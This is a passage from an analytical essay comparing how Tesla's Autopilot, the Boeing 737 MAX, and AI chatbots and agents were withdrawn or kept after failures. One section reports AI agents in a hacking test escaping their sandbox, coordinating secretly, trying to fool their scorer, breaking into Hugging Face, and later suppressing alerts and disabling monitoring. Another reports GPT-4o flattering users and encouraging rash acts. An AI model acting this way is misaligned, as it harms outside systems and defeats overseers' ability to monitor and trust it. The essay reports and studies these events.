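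The NTSB was more critical of Tesla. In September 2017 it attributed Brown's death to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's overreliance on Autopilot, but it added that Autopilot's design had allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods. During 37 minutes of driving with Autopilot on, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The NTSB reached a similar conclusion about a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which Autopilot steered a Model X into a highway barrier while its driver was probably playing a game on his phone. It recommended better driver monitoring, but it has no power to make carmakers follow its recommendations.

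NHTSA does have that power. It opened a defect inquiry in August 2021, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road, and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In the remaining 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel.

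NHTSA concluded that Autopilot steered well enough to make drivers confident but did too little to check that they were watching the road. On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had made with Autopilot. This was more than two years after NHTSA opened its inquiry and seven and a half years after Brown's death. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disputed the agency's findings but agreed to add warnings.

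### Whether the recall worked

NHTSA closed the defect inquiry in April 2024 and immediately opened another into the recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the update and the agency's doubts about it. Tesla had enlarged the warnings on two models and tightened its checks on drivers just after they turned on Autopilot and, off highways, as they approached traffic lights or stop signs. A driver who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week.

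The update also addressed the accidental shutoffs. Previously, a driver who nudged the wheel could cancel Autosteer while cruise control kept the car moving, and might not notice that the car had stopped steering itself. Tesla added a setting that turned both off together, so that the car slowed noticeably. But on cars already sold, the setting was off by default and the owner had to turn it on in a menu. NHTSA's testers could also change it while driving.

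By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, spread across all three types. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The 20 crashes are weak evidence, since about two million cars were due to receive the update and NHTSA recorded no injuries in them. A fair test would compare crashes per mile, and the agency asked Tesla for the mileage needed for this, reported weekly with Autopilot on and separately for cars with and without the update.

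By January 2026, Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers now watch the road.

### Lawsuits and newer systems

A jury imposed the first large financial penalty over Autopilot's design. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网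 (2026).

Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that such large awards discourage useful innovation. They asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they say Florida law requires. That limit would cut the total from about $243 million to about $172 million, still far more than Cruise paid in penalties.

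Other cases concern what Tesla told its customers. California's case against the name "Autopilot" ended with Tesla dropping the name from its marketing there. Buyers are also suing over Tesla's self-driving claims, and the company has asked a federal appeals court to stop them from suing as a group. It argues that there is no proof they all saw the statement at issue, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

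Tesla's more advanced system, "Full Self-Driving", also handles turns and traffic lights but still requires a driver's supervision. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million cars with the system after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened a second inquiry, into 2.88 million cars, according to a Xinhua report carried by 新浪汽车 (2026). NHTSA had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for instance by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Fourteen of these reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people.

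Tesla also runs a taxi service, Robotaxi. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reported that NHTSA was reviewing a petition about speeding near schools, which covers only about 1,000 vehicles. But if one of them hits a child with nobody at the wheel, Tesla won't be able to blame an inattentive driver, as it did in the Benavides case.

### How one sensor could bring down a 737 MAX

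The 737 MAX was a new version of an old jet, with larger engines that Boeing had to mount higher and farther forward. When the nose was very high and the aircraft was close to stalling, the new engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS could activate only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up, and an airliner in normal service should rarely have needed it.

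The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), which certifies American aircraft, a false high reading from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down even though the aircraft was climbing normally. The pilot could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabilizer by a set amount, whatever its current position. If the pilot only partly undid a push, the movements added up until pulling back on the column could no longer raise the nose.

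Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* counts 24 rounds of this in the first crash and attributes the repetition to a single coding mistake. MCAS should have stayed off until the angle of attack returned to normal, but it was programmed to act again once the pilot had used the switch.

Pilots could stop the cycle by cutting power to the stabilizer's motor, but they first had to work out what was happening. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The failed sensor also made the control column shake violently and set off false warnings about speed and altitude. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test, years before the crashes, in which one of Boeing's own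 test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic".

### Between the two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive with instructions for pilots on how to respond if the stabilizer kept moving by itself. Neither the directive nor a bulletin Boeing had sent the day before mentioned MCAS by name. The FAA regarded the directive as temporary and expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019.

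In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's 30-year life, even with the directive in force. The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, presents this as a prediction of one crash every two years that the FAA then ignored.

That is a little unfair, because the projection covered an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and only a few hundred were flying. If all 4,800 flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Some 300 aircraft flying for the seven months until the expected fix would have had about a 2% chance of another crash. On those numbers, waiting for the software was a defensible risk, though a 2% chance of losing a full airliner is high by modern aviation standards.

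The 737 MAX had been in service for only 17 months and had already crashed once in fewer than 200 aircraft-years. Either Lion Air had been extremely unlucky, or the directive had to make the aircraft about 50 times safer. The FAA's staff had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to MCAS. If half the pilots failed, the same method would give one crash in about 190 aircraft-years, which is close to what had happened. One crash can't establish a precise rate, but it should have made the FAA doubt an assumption that it had not tested on ordinary airline crews.

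Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA after both crashes, defended the decision to Congress. He said the agency had believed the directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. A National Academies panel later recommended 13 improvements to how the FAA assesses risk, although the agency refused to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian.

Boeing, meanwhile, kept delivering aircraft. The fleet grew by nearly 150 in less than five months, to 387.

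### The grounding and the return to service

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Within two days, China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX. On the evening of March 12, the FAA still insisted that its data gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning, Boeing showed FAA officials satellite data indicating that the flight's path closely resembled that of the Lion Air flight. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the flaps were up, so MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon.

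The FAA lifted its grounding order for the 737 MAX on November 18, 2020, after, by its own count, more than 60,000 hours of work. Boeing had to fix several faults.

| Fault | Required change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | The software compares both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could act repeatedly | It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
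| Repeated pushes could overpower the pilots | A limit leaves them enough control to raise the nose with the column alone |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors didn't work on over 80% of the fleet | The alert works on every aircraft |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabilizer | The two flight computers check each other and shut down faulty commands |

Airlines had to install the new software, separate some wiring and test the sensors on each aircraft before it flew again. Every American airline pilot had to complete special training, including time in a simulator, before flying the aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. Before the crashes, avoiding simulator training had been one of Boeing's main goals for the aircraft. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions, and the European regulator,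 EASA, issued its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* in January 2021.

The FAA's most important condition was that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safety must not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure. No driver assistance system could meet an equivalent rule, because a driver who looks away at the wrong moment may have only a second or two to prevent a crash.

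### Blame on drivers and pilots

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA emphasized the pilots' mistakes. In February 2019, FAA officials told two members of Congress that the accident was a "one-off". Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, later told the committee's staff that the FAA had let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software because pilots were "part of the system" and the agency counted on them to respond in certain ways.

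Tesla relies on drivers in the same way, and its drivers' behavior often makes it easy to blame them. Brown had ignored warnings, the Mountain View driver was probably playing a game, and McGee was reaching for his phone. Sometimes the driver's actions fully explain a crash. In June 2026, a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). The NTSB then found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

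Designers share responsibility for a driver's mistake if they should have expected it. NHTSA called the misuse of Autopilot "foreseeable", and the Benavides jury divided the blame between McGee and Tesla. Blaming the operator still protected Autopilot for much longer than it protected the 737 MAX, probably because it is much easier to believe that hundreds of ordinary drivers were careless than that two trained airline crews made the same fatal mistake within five months.

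But blame can't be the whole explanation. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing and the FAA kept blaming the pilots after the second crash, but the 737 MAX stayed grounded.

### What the regulator had to prove

American carmakers certify their own cars and don't need a permit to sell them. To force a recall, NHTSA has to show that a car has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. With Autopilot, it had to collect hundreds of crash reports and then persuade Tesla, which never accepted the agency's analysis. A regulator in that position tends to settle for a remedy the company is willing to offer. These limits on NHTSA's power best explain the slow, mild response to Autopilot. They are also consistent with the faster response to Cruise, whose permits California could suspend immediately.

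It explains much less about the 737 MAX. The FAA had approved the aircraft, and once it decided to ground the fleet, it needed only hours to do so. The law didn't require it to wait for matching flight data, and regulators in other countries hadn't waited. The FAA in effect held itself to the burden of proof that the law imposes on NHTSA.

One reason may be that the FAA was judging its own work. A draft FAA review from February 2019 found that MCAS had complied with every regulation. An agency that has just certified an aircraft may find it hard to believe that a system that meets the rules can cause fatal crashes. NHTSA had no such approval to defend, although its 40% figure put it in an awkward position.

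### Cars and aircraft already sold

Two million cars with Autopilot belonged to private owners, many of whom used it every day. Removing it would have angered them and probably led to lawsuits. It would not have been technically difficult, since Tesla can suspend Autopilot for a single careless driver and updated nearly the whole fleet over the internet. The number of cars may have mattered less because of owners' opposition than because it scattered the evidence. Fourteen deaths among two million cars over several years look like ordinary road accidents unless somebody collects the reports and looks for a pattern.

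The 737 MAX fleet was tiny by comparison, and only 59 airlines operated it, so regulators could reach every operator within a day. Each crash also killed everyone on board and led to a full international investigation, so the pattern was visible after two crashes. If a large number of units sold protects a system from being taken out of use, it does so mainly when each accident kills only one or two people.

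### The cost of stopping

Grounding the 737 MAX was very expensive. Boeing cut production from 52 aircraft a month to 42 in April 2019, stopped it in January 2020 and had about 400 finished aircraft in storage. Airlines could not use planes they had already paid for. The prospect of such costs gave Boeing a strong reason to favor pilot error as the explanation for the crashes, and the committee found that schedule and cost had shaped many of the company's earlier decisions. Despite the cost, regulators kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months, far longer than Boeing had expected.

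Withdrawing Autopilot would have disrupted its users much less than grounding the 737 MAX disrupted airlines, because a Tesla can still be driven without Autopilot, while an airline can't fly passengers on a grounded jet. If disruption to users had decided the matter, Autopilot should have been the easier of the two to withdraw. Tesla had more to lose than its users did, because it sold its cars partly on the promise that they would drive themselves.

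Both regulators also had an easier option than halting use of the system, which was to rely more on the pilot or driver. The FAA sent pilots a revised procedure, and Tesla's recall gave drivers more warnings. Such measures are quick and let everyone keep using the system, but they depend on human intervention, which had failed to prevent the earlier crashes. A second 737 MAX crash exposed that weakness four months later. Nobody can tell how much the Autopilot warnings helped without the mileage figures that NHTSA requested from Tesla.

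## Chatbots and AI agents withdrawn, restricted or kept after a failure

Switching off a chatbot costs far less than grounding an airliner. Companies have often switched off chatbots within days, mostly over failures that embarrassed the company but didn't seriously injure anyone.

| System | Failure | Harm | Time to action | What the company removed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft, 2016) | Racist and abusive tweets | Offense | About 16 hours after launch | The whole bot | Briefly, by accident |
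| Galactica (Meta, 2022) | Convincing but false scientific text | Possible misinformation | Within three days of launch | The public demonstration | No |
| Tessa (National Eating Disorders Association, 2023) | Dieting advice for people with eating disorders | Possible harm to health | About a day after a user publicized it | The whole bot | No |
| Bing chat (Microsoft, 2023) | Hostile and manipulative replies | Distress | Ten days after launch | Long conversations | Yes, in steps |
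| Gemini (Google, 2024) | Historically false images of people | Offense | Three weeks after launch | Images of people | Yes, after six months |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI, 2025) | Flattery and encouragement of rash acts | Possible harm to mental health | Three days after release | The update | An earlier version replaced it |
| Grok (xAI, July 2025) | Antisemitic posts | Offense | The same day | Text replies on X | Yes, within days |
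| Character.AI (2025) | Chats that lawsuits linked to teenagers' suicides | Deaths, with the cause in dispute | About a year after the first such suit | Open-ended chat for under-18s | Adults kept it |
| Grok (xAI, January 2026) | Sexualized images of real people, including children | Abuse of the people shown | About two weeks | Some image editing | Other image tools stayed |

The times are only roughly comparable, since some are measured from a launch and others from a complaint or lawsuit. Even so, companies acted fastest over offensive or false text and slowest in the one case that involved deaths. A screenshot can prove that Grok posted something antisemitic, but a court may need years to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. What each company stood to lose probably mattered too, since Meta lost little by taking down a free demonstration, while Character.AI had to turn away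 regular users.

### Tay's 16 hours on Twitter

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American's way of talking and learned from its conversations. Twitter users worked together to make it post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline the next day. Microsoft apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

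Microsoft already ran a similar bot in China, XiaoIce, which about 40 million people used. XiaoIce had a long and good record, but with a different audience in a different country, so that record was weak evidence about how Tay would cope with hostile Americans on Twitter.

Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could "better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with our principles and values", according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Five days later, it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test. Tay tweeted about drugs, and Microsoft shut it down again. In December, Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo, which avoided politics and religion.

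### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Users soon found that Gemini often got the race of historical figures wrong. Google stopped it from making images of people on February 22 (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024). The next day a Google senior vice president published an apology, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

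Gemini continued to answer questions and generate images that didn't include people. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that the company would keep working on the problem "for however long it takes", according to Allyn (2024). Google restored the generation of images of people in late August, at first only for paying users, and still barred realistic pictures of identifiable individuals.

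The feature was unavailable for about nine times as long as its first period in service. The pause was about two-thirds as long as Uber's break from road testing after Elaine Herzberg's death, although Gemini's pictures had injured nobody. Google could wait because most of its product still worked. When a company loses little by extending a pause, the pause's length is a poor measure of how serious the failure was.

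### GPT-4o and the testers who had doubts

In April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated the chatbot's model, GPT-4o. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

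The update then passed through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it measured or found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Results generally looked good, but no test for launch measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model's behavior felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health |
| Trial with a small group of users | They seemed to like the new version |

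The trial was unlikely to catch the flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause it. A model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well. The experts' unease was the most independent evidence OpenAI had, but the company weighed it against the good results and released the update. It later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

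The idea of trust asymmetry assumes that people notice a failure, so it doesn't fully account for GPT-4o's flattery. Yang and colleagues' participants learned when their aid was wrong, but nobody told ChatGPT's users that its praise was undeserved. Someone it congratulated for quitting a job in a rage might at first have trusted it more, when the failure should have lowered their trust.

It is unclear whether this failure was severe. OpenAI acknowledged a risk to mental health but did not report any injuries. If dangerous encouragement had harmed just one in a million of its 500 million weekly users, 500 people would have been harmed.

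OpenAI responded by changing how it decides on releases. Problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unhealthy personality, can now block a launch even if they are hard to quantify and the user trial looks good. The company also began adding tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, planned an early trial for volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, relatively thin, but he compared its fuller account to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

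The new power to block a launch is the most important change, because under the old process testers gave the right warning and OpenAI ignored it. It is also the hardest change for outsiders to check. They can't see how OpenAI responds the next time a few testers object to a model that users like, though they can see whether it publishes release notes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A failure in July 2026 happened during an internal test at OpenAI, so rules about launches did not prevent it. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack, and the models had weaker safeguards than its customers get. They ran as agents, which could carry out long series of actions on their own. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

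Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated on site. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers.

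Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents already had an answer that would have passed. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, though OpenAI's version didn't. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

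The agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. This harm was well short of death or serious injury, and under the near-miss test that Hong Kong's air accident investigators use, the failure could be judged either severe or not. One defense held, because Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, but that defense was the victim's, and most of OpenAI's had already failed.

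OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service, and the security team rebuilt it and let the tests resume. The leaders handling that outage didn't know what the other team had seen. As with Waymo's construction zones, the repair fixed only part of the problem, and the rest soon returned. OpenAI later found that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company's technical report as an admission that it had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

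The independent investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the researchers wrote that their report noted any removal important to their conclusions. They also admitted that, while editing, they had considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They stood by their findings, and despite these limits, the report is much better evidence than the company's word alone.

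### What OpenAI paused

ChatGPT's users would hardly have noticed OpenAI's response. The company deactivated the internal research model that had led the attack, but it had never planned to release it (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, and OpenAI kept offering it to customers.

OpenAI defended that choice by saying that customers use the models in a safer setup than the one in the test. When it repeated the hacking tasks with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The comparison is useful, but OpenAI designed it after the incident and ran it on its own models.

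The larger effects were on models still in development. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. This monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. If the system raises its most serious kind of alert and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

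The break-in was only part of the reason for these measures. OpenAI had decided in August that Astra, a forthcoming model that played no part in the attack, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had some reason to prefer that explanation, because it makes the pause look planned, but Astra's abilities would have justified stricter security anyway.

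The large training run restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra would be available soon, but that only selected testers would have access to its most advanced hacking abilities. In simulations based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Astra never tried to reach forbidden systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried in 56% of tests.

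As with Uber's revised software, the engineers already knew which failure to look for. An AI model might also behave well in such a simulation partly because it suspects a test. The agents in July spent days working out how OpenAI would score them. The new safeguards also rely on monitoring, which agents may be able to defeat. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

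### Lawsuits instead of a suspended permit

California could stop Cruise's driverless taxis by suspending a permit. OpenAI needed no such permit to train, test or sell its models, so the people who wanted to restrain it had to go to court.

A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, was the first to sue OpenAI, on September 29, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). It accused the company of breaking California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group tried to block an obvious defense by invoking a state law in force since January 2026, under which a company that developed or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI's agents had no human operator to blame, as Tesla could blame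 drivers and Boeing could blame pilots, and the law is meant to stop companies from blaming the software instead. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without enough protection, and of misleading the public about its testing. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court order to stop the harm, fines of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had added.

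Nearly four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and this suit, compared with the 22 days it took to suspend Cruise, and Bonta must still persuade a judge. The state had one other means of pressure, though it doesn't include the power to switch a model off. When Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

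As in the Cruise case, part of the dispute is about candor. Bonta demanded documents in September and, according to the complaint, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted files. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. Stanciuc writes that, by the company's own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In August, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring had raised an alarm on July 19, and that its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already disclosed an intrusion on July 16. No court has yet tested either account.

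### Disputed causes and quick replacements

In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide, sued OpenAI over his death. The company denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Nobody can reconstruct a suicide as precisely as engineers reconstructed the Cruise crash, which they did to the hundredth of a second. California Attorney General Rob Bonta conceded that perfection was "impossible" but called the death "avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

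Death counts are much less useful for judging chatbots than for judging cars. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time. At the world's average suicide rate, about 9 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 1,200 people in a group that size would die by suicide every week even if chatbots had no effect. A user's death is therefore almost no evidence against a chatbot by itself. The evidence is in what the chatbot wrote, and lawyers can still argue about whether different words would have saved the person. A company in such a dispute can more easily keep its product running than one whose car was filmed dragging a pedestrian.

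Reversing a mistake is also easier with chatbots than with cars. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day, because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers and the company had kept the earlier version. Tesla and Waymo can update cars remotely too, but they first have to write a fix, and an older version of driving software may have dangers of its own. Companies lose this advantage when they let people download a model. Meta took down Galactica's demonstration but couldn't recall the copies researchers already had.

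Models are also replaced quickly. In July, OpenAI deactivated the model that led the Hugging Face attack, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more capable than any model it had offered before the attack. An order against a single model would soon have become irrelevant, which may be why California's suit targets how the company develops and tests all its models.

### Whether people used the next product less

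ChatGPT provides the only useful series of figures, and it shows no collapse.

| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | 500 million | Rollback of the GPT-4o update |
| September 2025 | Over 700 million | |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million | |
| Late July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion | Disclosure of the Hugging Face attack |
| Early November 2026 | 1.2 billion | |

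The February figure comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, and the July figure from *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Use grew by about 40% in the five months after the GPT-4o rollback. Growth had slowed well before the Hugging Face attack, to around 11% between February and July 2026, and it sped up afterward. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in the two months to November 2.

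These numbers don't rule out a small effect. If ChatGPT had nearly a billion users in late July and about a billion in early September, it may have barely grown in the weeks after the disclosure. But the figures are rounded, so it could have grown by tens of millions, and any slowdown could be partly because students use chatbots less in August. As with Waymo's rides, growth in new places could also mask departures elsewhere.

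Users had little reason to leave over the Hugging Face attack, since it didn't affect their accounts or conversations. GPT-4o is a more telling example because users had experienced the faulty version themselves. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. At least those customers were still attached to the model despite its flattery in April.

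Evidence is missing for the other cases. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published anything showing whether Tay discouraged people from using Zo, and Google hasn't released weekly figures for Gemini from before and after its pause. Morning Consult found that Gemini's net trust among Americans rose in the year to April 2026, but that year began long after Gemini had resumed generating images of people. Meta and the eating disorder association offered their bots so briefly, or to so few people, that there was hardly any earlier use to compare.

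### Failures that leave no record

All these cases became famous, which makes them a poor sample. Researchers who want a broader one often turn to the AI Incident Database, but it depends on submitted reports, most of them from the press. It won't include a failure that nobody noticed or that a company fixed quietly.

In late July, OpenAI reported a small number of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials to enter outside accounts. By November, according to Stanciuc, the company had told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and it had warned dozens of other organizations that agents had entered their systems. Anthropic, a rival AI company, found only after OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging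 Face* (2026).

Withdrawal can look more common than it is because failures that don't lead to it may go unreported. Suppose companies have 100 serious failures and withdraw the system after 10 of them. If the press covers all 10 withdrawals but only a fifth of the other 90 failures, the public record will contain 28 cases, and 36% of them will have ended in withdrawal, compared with 10% of all failures.

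Quiet withdrawals create the opposite error. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If its staff had caught the model's flattery on the first evening and restored the old version overnight, a few users might have noticed the difference, but no database would have recorded the withdrawal.

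## Staging deployment so that a failure stays small

OpenAI had already released its flattering version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users when it noticed a problem. A company can't foresee every failure, but it can control how many people are using a system when one appears. In a staged deployment, a company releases a system in steps, each larger or harder than the last, and sets conditions for moving to the next step. It then has to judge how well a safe record at one step predicts safety at the next.

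### The arithmetic of expansion

Suppose a driverless taxi service has completed n trips without a severe failure and plans m more. Its true failure rate per trip, λ, is unknown. An assessor with no other evidence might start from a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally likely. Under the Poisson model, the probability of n trips without a failure is e^(−λn), so after those trips the probability density of λ is

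n × e^(−λn)

where the n in front makes the total probability 1. For any given λ, the chance of no failure in the next m trips is e^(−λm). Averaging this over all values of λ from zero upward gives

∫ n × e^(−λn) × e^(−λm) dλ = n / (n + m)

If the next stage is as large as all use so far, the chance of completing it without a failure is 50%. If it is ten times as large, the chance is 9%. For a 95% chance, the next stage can be only about a twentieth as large as all use so far.

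Small steps limit how many failures happen before the company can react. Suppose one trip in 100,000 ends in a severe failure, and the company needs ten days after the first one to understand it and stop the service. In that time, it should expect 0.1 further failures if it runs 1,000 trips a day, and ten if it runs 100,000. Small steps don't make an eventual failure less likely, though. If each doubling has a 50% chance of passing without a failure, a service that grows from 10,000 trips to 80,000 has a 12.5% chance of avoiding one (½ × ½ × ½), whether it grows in three doublings or a single jump.

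### Better evidence than a flat prior

The flat prior is pessimistic because it gives too much weight to terrible systems. It assigns the same probability to a taxi that fails on 50% to 60% of its trips as to one that fails on fewer than 10%, though nobody would put the first on the road. It also assigns zero probability to a system having no dangerous fault, so a large enough expansion always seems almost certain to produce a failure, however good the record.

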